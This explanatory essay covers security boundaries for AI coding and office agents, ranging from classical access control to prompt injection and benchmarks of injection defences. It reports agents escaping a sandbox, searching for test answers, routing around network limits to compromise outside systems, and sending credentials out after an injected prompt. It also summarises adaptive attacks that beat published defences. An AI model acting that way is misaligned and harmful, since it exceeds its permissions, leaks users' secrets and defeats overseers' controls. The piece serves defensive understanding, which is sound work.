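# Security boundaries for AI tools with system access: why limits on what a model can read and do are hard to guarantee

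## What an AI tool with system access is, and what would count as a hard boundary

An AI tool with system access is a program that lets a language model act on a computer as well as write text. The model itself only takes in and produces text. When it outputs a request to open a file, run a command or post a message (a "tool call"), ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer. A model running in such a loop is called an agent. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Copilot CLI from GitHub are agents for programmers, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork does general office work in a folder that the user selects.

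System access makes these tools useful, but it also makes their failures more damaging. *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's 2026 account of its own agents, splits the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the most damage it could do, known as the blast radius. It reports that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the blast radius keeps growing. A year earlier, Anthropic's engineers would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service; such access is now routine. A security boundary caps the blast radius by limiting what the tool can read, change or send, even after something has gone wrong. How far a boundary can be trusted depends on what enforces it, which is easiest to see by following one task through the loop.

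### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a code file. The software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the context contains in Codex: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a message about file permissions and network access, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder, and finally the request. Most of these pieces have a role, such as "system" or "user", that indicates how much weight the model should give them.

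Anthropic works through this same request in its guide for developers. In the first turn, the model outputs a tool call to run the tests. The software runs them and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the context. The model then outputs calls to read the code file and its test file, and the software adds their contents. After that, the model calls tools to make an edit and rerun the tests, which pass. In the fourth turn, the model outputs only a sentence describing the fix to the user, with no tool call, so the loop ends.

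The model only produced text. Separate software acted on that text and accessed the disk, so a check can be placed between the request and the action. If the check blocks the request, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries a different approach, according to Anthropic. A boundary therefore has to withstand repeated attempts. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single user message.

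The context grows as the tool works. In Codex, each new prompt repeats the previous one exactly and adds the latest output at the end. By the last turn of the bug fix, the context contains the company's instructions, the user's request, the source code and whatever the tests printed. If a file held a password, the context contains that too, along with any sentence a stranger managed to write into the project. When the context nears its maximum size, the software replaces the older parts with a summary, and Anthropic warns in *How Claude Code works* that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A user who typed "leave the configuration files alone" at the start cannot be sure that the model still has that instruction an hour later.

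### What these tools can reach by default

Operating systems grant permissions to user accounts, and a program, including an AI agent, normally inherits the permissions of the person who starts it. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." An agent can therefore normally read the user's private keys or old tax returns without anyone deciding to give it that access.

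Products limit this access in different ways. Current versions of Claude Code start in "auto mode", in which a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. A user can switch to manual mode, where the tool needs the user's approval before it edits files or runs most commands. Anthropic explains that even in manual mode, the boundary of the project folder is a permission prompt, and a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

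Claude Code also offers a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a program can reach. As of May 2026, users had to turn it on themselves. The sandbox confines writing to the working folder, but by default it lets programs read almost everything on the computer. It covers only shell commands (those typed at a command line) and the programs they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files go through the permission system instead. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it.

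Codex also runs with a real user's permissions, as the OpenAI engineer Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, but its sandbox is on from the start. By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere but write only in the folder where the user is working, and it can't reach the internet. Bolin points out that the sandbox applies to the shell tool Codex provides, but that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. MCP servers are add-on programs that connect a model to other services.

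GitHub warns that, under automatic approval, Copilot CLI has the same access to files as the user and can run any command the user can. Approving one deletion for the rest of a session also approves every later deletion in that session. GitHub calls the folder limits "heuristic" and does not guarantee protection for files outside the folders the user has marked as trusted. Copilot CLI has since gained support for sandboxed execution, which Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot for the Command Line* describes.

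Where the vendors set firm defaults, they restrict writing much more than reading. That makes sense if the main worry is an agent damaging someone's files by mistake. It does less to prevent the theft of secrets, and Codex relies on its ban on network access for that.

### Hard boundaries and soft limits

A hard boundary is a limit enforced by a fixed check outside the model, and it holds whatever the model outputs. A soft limit depends on the model, another model or a person judging correctly each time. For example, an instruction in the prompt not to open the password file is a soft limit, but the limit is hard if the operating system refuses to open that file for the agent's account.

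OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* makes nearly the same distinction between the controls on Codex. The sandbox mode sets what Codex can technically do when it runs a command, and the approval policy sets when it must stop and ask for approval.

Soft limits can work well and still let some unwanted actions through. Anthropic reports that the classifier behind auto mode misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands. People also let unwanted actions through. Users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each prompt the more of them they saw. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

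Placing a check outside the model doesn't by itself make it a hard boundary. Wiesen's team first tried to block Codex's network access on Windows by changing settings that many programs read before connecting. This stopped a lot of ordinary traffic, but a program that ignored the settings could still connect, so Wiesen calls the limit "advisory". The team replaced it with firewall rules tied to a separate user account that the agent's commands run under.

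That prototype lacked what computer security has long called a reference monitor, a component that allows or refuses each request according to a stated policy. An everyday example is the part of an operating system that checks whether an account may open a file. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces a US government standard under which a reference monitor must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Resistance to tampering matters a good deal for agents because they routinely write files. OpenAI therefore makes Codex's settings folder read-only when it lies inside a workspace that the agent may otherwise edit.

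The "always invoked" requirement is called complete mediation, and it means that every route to a resource must pass through the check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, several American universities and other companies, identifies a failure of complete mediation in an incident at OpenAI. The company was running agents in internal training and evaluation with some of the usual safeguards off. Network restrictions blocked direct connections, but a shared service for fetching software packages could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. Without direction from any outside attacker, the agents used this service and went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

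The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. For a coding agent, these include the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* excludes the model from this base and treats it as a possible attacker, so a mistake by the model should not be able to break the boundary, although a bug in the sandbox can. The same reasoning counts against using a second model as the reference monitor. Nobody can specify exactly which requests that model will refuse, so nobody can check that it refuses the right ones.

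Least privilege means giving a program or person only the access the task needs. The agent in the bug fix needs the project folder and the command that runs the tests. It does not need the user's mail, but it may well be able to open that mail when it runs under the user's own account.

A hard boundary can still fail. Its guarantee holds only if the policy forbids the right things, the trusted base has no exploitable bugs, and mediation has no gaps. Engineers can examine these conditions before anything goes wrong, which is the advantage over a limit they can assess only by measuring how often it fails.

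### Misuse, misbehaviour and attack

Anthropic's engineers group the risks to and from an agent by their source. User misuse can be malicious or careless, such as telling the agent to get around an annoying check or to run a destructive command that the user does not understand. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. The engineers have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. They do not expect this risk to fade simply because models improve, since more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions.

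The remaining source is outside attackers, who may attack the surrounding software by conventional means or use prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow instructions its user did not intend. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of UT Austin course slides, distinguishes a direct form, in which the attacker controls the prompt, from an indirect form, in which the attacker controls a file, web page, email or tool output that the agent reads later. In the bug fix, an indirect injection could be a comment that a stranger left in the test file. The model would receive the comment in the same context as the programmer's request, and as the same kind of text.

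Some real cases fall into more than one category. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, running an authorised test, emailed an employee a prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Across 25 runs of the prompt, Claude sent the credentials out 24 times. An attacker wrote the instructions, a careless user supplied them, and the model followed them. Anthropic's model-level defences check for actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user appeared to have asked for every step. The engineers concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented the theft, by blocking the outgoing request whatever its purpose and keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

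This is why a hard boundary should hold against all three sources. The check depends only on the request, not on the reason for it. Credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leave it, whether the cause is a tricked employee, an inventive model or a thief. A defence built for only one cause would first have to identify the cause, and the February test suggests how unreliable that can be. Designers also cannot assume that protection against accidents will work against deliberate attacks. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, told the US Air Force that the systems of the day gave limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against deliberate ones.

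Misuse by the user is difficult to prevent because the user often controls the tool's permissions. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside the sandbox, and in the ordinary permission flow the user's approval is enough. A setting disables these retries. A boundary is hard against a careless or malicious user only if someone else, such as an employer's administrator, sets it and the user cannot change it.

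### Reading, acting and sending

A limit on an agent can apply to what the model can read, what it can do, or where data may go afterwards. Hiding the credentials file from the agent in the bug fix limits what it reads. Confining its edits to the project folder limits what it does. A network rule limits where data may go. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the network rule for its own staff's use of Codex, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

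The limits on network and disk access depend on each other. Anthropic warns that an agent under an attacker's control could send out private keys if nothing restricts the network, and could tamper with system files to gain network access if nothing restricts the disk. Disclosure "has no undo", as the UT Austin slides put it, but a programmer can restore a ruined file from a saved copy.

Read permission controls whether an agent gets data, but not where the data goes afterwards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares access control to a yes-or-no gate and distinguishes it from information flow control, which labels data and restricts where it can go. The problem predates language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder used "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program work on data while ensuring that it cannot release the data.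 Agents release some data by design. Codex's model runs in the cloud, and the software on the user's machine sends it the context at every step. "No network access" applies to the commands the agent runs, but the contents of any file the model reads have already left the computer.

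## Access control in buildings and computers, and where the comparison fails

Most controls on AI agents resemble older ones used in buildings or operating systems. Each older control works only if a certain assumption about the person or program it lets in is true, and that assumption is often false for an agent.

### Keys, badges and vaults

Any key of the right shape opens a lock, whoever holds it, so the owner has to trust every keyholder not to lend or copy theirs. The lock also doesn't restrict what people do once inside, so a visitor can read any paper on the desks.

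A badge reader checks each badge against a list of people who may enter. The employer can remove someone from the list without changing the lock, and can keep a record of who came in and when. The employer still assumes that whoever uses a badge is its owner, and has to trust that person once inside.

Some cars come with a valet key, which opens the driver's door and starts the engine but does not open the boot or the glove compartment. The owner can hand it to a parking attendant without trusting the attendant with the luggage. This is an example of least privilege. But the key cannot be limited to parking, because an attendant who can start the engine to park the car can also drive it away.

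Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate what they call separation of privilege with a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. This protection depends on the two keyholders not falling for the same trick.

The military rule of need-to-know assumes the most about people. To see a document, a reader must have a clearance and need the document for their work. Once they have read it, no locked door can stop them from repeating what they remember. Secrecy then depends on the reader keeping quiet, which is why disclosing Top Secret material carries severe penalties.

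### Guards, lists and tickets

In computing, Saltzer and Schroeder start from the same picture of a wall around each thing that needs protection, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. Their simplest guard is hardware that checks every memory reference a program makes. Memory is a row of numbered locations, and a special register holds the lowest location the running program may use and how many locations beyond it the program may use. The hardware refuses any reference outside that range. Only the supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system, can change the numbers in the register. This is about as strong as a boundary can be, because nothing the program computes affects the comparison.

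When several users share files, the guard needs to know who may access which ones. An access control list works like the badge reader, with the guard holding a list of authorised users. A capability is an unforgeable ticket for a particular object. It works like a key, so whoever presents it gets access. Searching a list takes time at every request. Tickets are quick to check, but they are hard to track once people pass them around, and they make it harder to establish who is accountable. Most real systems combine the two, with a list at login and temporary tickets at lower levels of the system.

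The list can include more than one identity for the same person. Someone with access to valuable data may want a second identity without that access, to prevent accidents while doing unrelated work. Saltzer and Schroeder suggested this in 1975, and it is an early version of giving an agent its own account.

Several of their other design principles also bear on agents:

- **Fail-safe defaults.** The guard should refuse everything that nobody has expressly permitted. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and someone complains. A mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing.
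- **Economy of mechanism.** This is why a reference monitor has to be small: ordinary use rarely exposes its flaws, so people must inspect it line by line.
- **Least common mechanism.** Anything that several users share is a possible path between them. The package service that OpenAI's agents exploited was a shared mechanism of this sort.
- **Psychological acceptability.** People must find the protection easy enough to use correctly as a matter of routine.

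They offered these principles as warnings, not absolute rules, because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. The goal is to prevent all unauthorised use, and proving that a system achieves this would mean showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat.

Phones and browsers apply the same ideas. Android blocks each app from accessing other apps' files. Android's developers define a set of permissions, and an app's maker chooses which ones to ask the user for. Browsers follow the same-origin rule, under which a script from one website cannot read pages from another, even when the user is logged in to both. The browser can enforce this rule because it has the address each page came from.

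### Programs that leak what they may read

*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) uses an example with three users to show how a file can leak through someone who has permission to read it. Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick is loyal, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote as a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden purpose. Without Dick's knowledge, the editor copies Tom's file and gives Harry permission to read the copy. Every step obeys the access lists, and Dick's loyalty doesn't prevent the leak because he is unaware of it.

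*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) examines how to confine a borrowed program so that it leaks none of the customer's data to the program's owner. A customer can see wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no sign. The program could store the data until its owner next runs it, or write the data to a file that the owner can open. It could encode a little of the data in the bill, since the owner must receive a copy. It could also vary how heavily it loads the computer while another program measures the slowdown. Lampson called this last route a covert channel because nobody intended it for communication.

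His remedies require a confined program to be memoryless, meaning it cannot keep information from one call to the next. It may call other programs only if the customer trusts them or they are also confined. The customer must also determine in advance what goes into every legitimate output. This is feasible for a bill, because the customer can calculate the price from a published specification. Even if the customer does not fix the amount, a standard form can limit the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

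An assistant's legitimate output is an email, a report or a change to some code. Users cannot specify its contents in advance because they are asking the assistant to write it, and a page of free text can hold far more than a few bits. The memory condition is also hard to meet, because many agents save notes for later sessions even though the model itself keeps nothing between calls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app that used this kind of memory. Text in an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's stored memories, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker.

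Military computing produced a blunter rule. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out to model clearances and needs-to-know mathematically, and insisted on "absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy". The model that bears their names has two central rules, which Sandhu restates. Write λ(s) for the security level of a running program s, and λ(o) for the level of a file o:

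- s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- s may write to o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

A program running at the Secret level can therefore read Secret and Unclassified files, but it cannot write to an Unclassified one. Suppose Tom's file is Secret and Harry has no clearance. If Dick runs Harry's editor at the Secret level, the editor can still copy the file, but the copy is also Secret, so Harry cannot open it. Unlike ordinary file permissions, these rules cannot be changed by users, but they do not stop covert channels.

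The write rule applies to programs and not to people, because people are trusted not to leak information, while any program might contain a Trojan horse. Someone with a Secret clearance may therefore log in at the Unclassified level and write an Unclassified document. An AI assistant is a program that people treat rather like a colleague, but a stranger's text can turn it into something like a Trojan horse after it has started work. Under the write rule, an assistant that had read private mail could not answer a member of the public unless someone authorised an exception. That would be safe, but it would rule out much of what people want from an assistant.

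### The compiler that overwrote the bills

A guard can also identify a program correctly and still grant a request it should refuse. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) gives an example that he calls a "nearly true story". It is set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also changed it to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language and write them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. That directory also held BILL, the company's billing records.

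One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the licence. The compiler then overwrote the billing information with debugging output.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write in other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some customers might have legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler for each new one. The code was correct until the staff granted the licence, and to discover the problem they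 would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

The underlying fault was that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using. It was supposed to use its licence for the statistics and the customer's permission for the debugging output. Tymshare then added a command that let a program "switch hats" between sources of authority. Some programs soon needed more than two sources, and programs also needed to switch between kinds of authority other than file access.

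Hardy concluded that the compiler should hold a capability for STAT and nothing else in SYSX, and that a customer who wants debugging output should supply a capability for the file that will receive it. A capability both identifies the file and authorises writing to it, so a customer without one for BILL gains nothing by knowing its name. Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic, which built an operating system on capabilities. He therefore had an interest in praising the size and speed of such systems, but his argument about mixed authority does not depend on that praise.

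### A stranger's message in place of the file name

Now suppose that an assistant handles a user's mail and files, and that a stranger's email contains a request to forward a confidential contract.

| At Tymshare | With an AI assistant |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The assistant |
| Its licence to write to files in SYSX | Its access to the user's mail and files |
| A customer who may run the compiler but has no right to change the bills | A stranger who may email the user but has no right to read the contract |
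| The name BILL, given as the place for debugging output | A request, placed in a message that the assistant was only meant to read |
| The operating system finds the compiler's licence valid | The file service finds the assistant's credentials valid |
| Debugging output replaces the bills | The contract goes to the stranger |

In both cases, a program that already has access uses it on behalf of an outsider who never gains any. A check of the program's credentials alone would not prevent this.

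The comparison is imperfect because the stranger controls more than the customer did. The customer could choose only which file received the debugging output, and no file name could have made the compiler send the bills to a competitor. A stranger's message can influence both which file the assistant uses and which action it takes.

Capabilities also solve less of the problem for a model than for a compiler. A compiler has one piece of code that writes statistics and another that writes debugging output, so a programmer can attach the right ticket to each. A model produces every tool call from the whole context, and the software cannot determine from the call whether the user's request or the stranger's sentence prompted it. If the assistant holds a ticket for the contract, the stranger's text may lead it to present that ticket. Giving the assistant fewer tickets reduces what the stranger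 can gain, but the assistant can still misuse the ones it has.

### Which assumptions fail

Android's permissions suit programs that do a fixed set of jobs, because an app's developer can say in advance what it needs. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, an agent has no app developer to do this. The user describes a task in ordinary language, the task changes along the way, and someone or something has to work out the permissions from that description. This makes a good policy harder to write, but an operating system can still enforce a given policy on an agent as firmly as on a compiler.

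Classical access control also relies on a fixed set of requests, such as "open", "read" and "write". Agents partly meet this condition because their tool calls come from a fixed list too, but some of those calls reveal little. "Send this email" looks the same whether the user or a stranger wanted it sent, and "run this command" covers almost anything a computer can do.

Reviewing permissions one by one can miss dangerous combinations. Saltzer and Schroeder explained in 1975 that to find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever reach a file, one must also ask whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) applies similar reasoning to groups of agents. An agent with no access to sensitive data may be able to approve another agent's access, or to write a file that another agent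 reads and acts on. Parisel proposes a way to score such links when a company designs its system. A high score means the arrangement deserves review, but it is not evidence that data has ever moved along the link.

The assumption that software won't treat a document's text as instructions fails outright for AI models. If a comment in a customer's code read "delete the billing file", Tymshare's compiler would have skipped it. A model receives that sentence as the same kind of text as its user's request. Ordinary software sometimes takes instructions from content too, as when a browser runs scripts from a web page. But a browser can usually identify a script's source by its address, the website's owner decides which scripts to include, and the browser can confine embedded content to a restricted frame. For an agent, the source of an instruction is hard to establish, and *Agent Security is a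 Systems Problem* describes the available ways of containing a new instruction as "probabilistic at best".

Another problem is that a reader remembers what it has read. Consulting firms have a rule called the Chinese Wall for staff who might advise competitors. In Sandhu's account, a new consultant may read any bank's files, but after reading one bank's may not open another's. The rule is needed because the consultant can't be made to forget the first bank's files. Similarly, once an agent has read a password file and then a stranger's web page, anything it writes may draw on both. Deleting the password from the context may come too late, since the model may already have copied it into a command, a summary or a saved note. Unlike a consultant's employer, the software can discard the entire context and start again, but the agent then loses its work along with the password. This problem also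 affects the same-origin rule, which keeps two websites' scripts apart, because an agent that reads both sites for its user puts their contents in the same context.

Controls designed for untrustworthy programs apply best to AI agents. Lampson wanted to confine "an arbitrary program", and the Bell-LaPadula write rule assumes that any program could contain a Trojan horse. Neither approach requires the program to have a fixed purpose or to ignore what strangers write, so both apply to an agent with little change. They also have the same practical drawback. Total isolation would have been enough to confine a program in 1973, but Lampson rejected it as "quite impractical".

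### Employees also read widely and get deceived

A good objection to all this is that employees fail the same tests. Office workers read email from strangers, remember confidential information, do work that no fixed list describes, and sometimes fall for tricks. Companies still let accountants open email. They vet and train people, divide up the dangerous powers, keep records, hold people responsible, and accept an occasional loss. An agent that makes fewer mistakes than an employee seems to deserve the same treatment. The classical literature gives this some support. Saltzer and Schroeder accept that contracts can partly substitute for technical enforcement, and the Bell-LaPadula write rule does not apply to people.

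Auditing carries over well from buildings to AI tools, because software can record every tool call, while no manager could record everything an employee does. But a record helps only after the event. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can still get the papers but the damage alerts the owner. They add that computer systems rarely rely on this method, because a break-in usually causes no physical damage and a clever attacker can alter the records. Storing the log where the agent can't access it solves part of this problem.

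Staff training carries over less well to AI models. An employee who gets an odd request can ask a colleague, and after one fraud the whole office is on guard. A model normally begins each session from the same state, so a message that works once will probably work again. In Anthropic's February test, the same prompt succeeded almost every time. An attacker who can use the same model can also test messages on it in private until one works, which isn't possible with an employee.

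Fear of dismissal or prosecution restrains an employee, but neither would deter a model, so accountability falls on someone else. Saltzer and Schroeder define the user as the person who assumes accountability for a program's actions. With an agent, that person may not have chosen the action or even seen it. Liability still gives the user or the company a reason to limit what the agent can do.

Dividing up powers works for agents if the keyholders are independent. If they are two copies of one model, the same message may well fool both, and the second key would add little protection. A person makes a better second keyholder if they read what they approve. That is doubtful for routine requests, because Anthropic found that users pay less attention as prompts accumulate.

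Companies don't rely on training and trust alone for their human staff either. A bank trains its cashiers and also locks the vault. Comparing AI tools to employees is a fair argument for soft limits where a company can reverse or absorb the damage, such as a clumsy edit to a shared document. The argument is much weaker for customer records or signing keys, where even one disclosure may be unacceptable and a careful employer restricts its own staff.

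## Why the model cannot enforce its own limits

A language model cannot distinguish between sources of instructions as reliably as a bank cashier can tell a customer's request from a manager's order. The company's instructions, the user's request and text from third parties all reach the model in the same form, so it may not follow a rule in the prompt when other text conflicts with that rule.

### One sequence of tokens

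A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. Before each call to the model, the software converts the whole context into a single sequence of tokens. This sequence contains the general instructions, the request, the opened files and the fetched web pages, with special tokens marking where each piece begins and its role. The model uses the sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The same steps produce both ordinary sentences and tool calls.

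Write s for the instructions, u for the user's request and f for the fetched text. At each step the model computes

P(next token | s, u, f).

Nothing in this computation ensures that only s and u determine the tool call. In most agents, f has to influence it too. In the bug fix, for example, the test output determines which file the agent should open next. Some designs keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions, but an ordinary agent reads that text and plans in the same context.

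A sentence such as "the following passage is only data" adds more tokens to the sequence. Role markers are somewhat better, because the software can remove genuine markers from a stranger's text, which prevents forgery and keeps the label accurate. The label can influence the model's response in ways that depend on its training, but no fixed rule makes the model ignore an instruction inside the labelled passage.

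Likewise, an instruction not to reveal a password that is in the context only makes the password less likely to appear in the output.

### How databases and processors separate data from instructions

Older software had a similar weakness. Suppose a website looks up orders by pasting the customer's name into a query written in SQL, the language that many databases use. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name may get the database to run it. This attack, called SQL injection, can expose or alter an entire database.

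The remedy is a prepared statement, also called a parameterised query. The program first sends the query with an empty slot for the name. The database parses this query and fixes which operations it will perform. The program then supplies the name, which the database treats purely as a value. Nothing the visitor types can add an operation, because the database has already parsed the query.

Processors have a comparable protection called non-executable memory. Attackers used to place machine code in memory that a program had set aside for data, then get the processor to run it. With this protection, the operating system marks such regions as data, and the hardware blocks anything stored there from running.

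Each mechanism provides an exact guarantee that holds for every possible input, but neither makes a program completely safe. Programmers sometimes forget to use prepared statements, and attackers responded to non-executable memory by misusing code already in the program.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no parsing stage at which to fix the instructions before the data arrives. Inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may obey. This looks like SQL injection, but David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection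 as they can SQL injection.

The article calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could fix its compiler by changing how it received authority to write files, but David C argues that developers can only make a model's confusion less likely and less harmful. The history of SQL injection is also a warning. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had widely adopted databases without protecting them, and it took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults.

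Even if a model could perfectly separate instructions from data, false information could still mislead it. An agent that pays invoices might pay a forged one that lists a thief's account number, although the invoice contains no instructions to the model.

### What separation would mean for a model

Researchers have tried to define separation precisely enough to measure it. In 2024 Zverev and colleagues proposed a test in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* They take a small extra instruction, such as a request to include a particular word, and place it first among the model's instructions and then in the data. A model that separates the two should carry out the extra instruction in the first position and merely process it as text in the second. The score is

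separation = (number obeyed as instructions but not as data) ÷ (number obeyed as instructions).

A score of 1 means that the model never obeyed an instruction in the data that it would have obeyed in the proper place. The score is an average over a chosen list of test instructions, so even a perfect score would not rule out that the model would obey an instruction worded differently.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets a stricter standard, "provable separation". Besides separating instructions from data, it would require the system to have a deterministic way to decide which new instructions are safe to follow. Databases do not face this requirement, but agents do because they often should follow instructions they find during a task, such as the installation steps in a project's documentation.

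Existing defences aim lower, and most of them use one of these methods:

- **Delimiters and reminders.** Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request is the last thing in the context.
- **Training.** Developers train a model to rank its sources, with the system's instructions above the user's and both above anything in a tool result. This ranking is called an instruction hierarchy. Other training methods, such as StruQ and MetaSecAlign, use examples of attacks to teach the model to ignore instructions in data.
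- **Classifiers.** A separate model inspects the text going in or the output coming out, and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack.
- **Hidden checks.** MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the fetched text, and MELON blocks it.

David C accepts that such methods can make attacks harder, but warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

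### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack until it works. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested 12 published defences against this kind of attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025).

Their automated attacks all followed the same cycle. A program proposed text, scored how close it came to the attacker's goal, kept the most promising versions and used them to produce new ones. One attack used a language model to rewrite earlier attempts based on feedback. Another used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on its own successes. The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to plant injections in simulated office tasks.

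Ten of the defences dealt with prompt injection. The results for eight of them are directly comparable in kind, though the test conditions varied:

| Defence | Method | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeated request | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | above 90% |
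| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The success rate of fixed attacks had been as low as 1% against the two prompting methods and 2% against MetaSecAlign. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried. Data Sentinel, another hidden check, prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of an attack. The attackers found text that changed the model's task but still let it repeat the secret word. The remaining two defences were against jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's own rules, and attacks on them succeeded at least 96% of the time.

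The classifiers failed partly because many successful injections looked like ordinary office procedure. A classifier strict enough to block them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text. Combining several classifiers did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still think classifiers are worth using because they are easy to add and stop simple attacks.

In a selected set of scenarios where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

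These conditions favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and many attempts. Some also received the classifier's confidence score after each try, which a stranger sending an email would not normally see. The researchers tested whether the defences could withstand a determined attacker, and nearly all the defences failed. The percentages therefore do not measure the chance that a single malicious email will work.

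### How well current models resist

Newer models resist injection much better than those figures might suggest. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published in September 2026 to describe the model's testing, includes a test using 1,804 attacks from public contests. Gray Swan had selected these attacks because they worked on many different models. Against Fable 5.1, they succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

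The same system card also includes a much harder test. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each of those same scenarios. Its newest attacker produced very different numbers:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contest attacks, success on one attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Contest attacks, success within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Trained coding attacker, share of attempts that succeeded | 57% | 91% |
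| The same, with injection detectors on | 13% | 18% |
| Scenarios broken at least once, with detectors on | 36 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The successful attacks behind Fable 5.1's 57% all came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A classifier meant to prevent misuse for hacking had sent about 64% of the requests to that model. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, and none of those led to a successful attack. One safeguard had weakened another, and the actual product would switch users to the older model in the same way. Anthropic regards the test as deliberately harsh, because real attackers seldom know the exact task and they risk discovery when they try repeatedly.

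The risk also depends on what the agent is doing. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, only two of 2,800 attacks succeeded. In 110 browser scenarios, about 2.6% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with auto mode. That is a strong result for auto mode, but Anthropic's testers had developed the attacks against an older model and not against the full set of safeguards.

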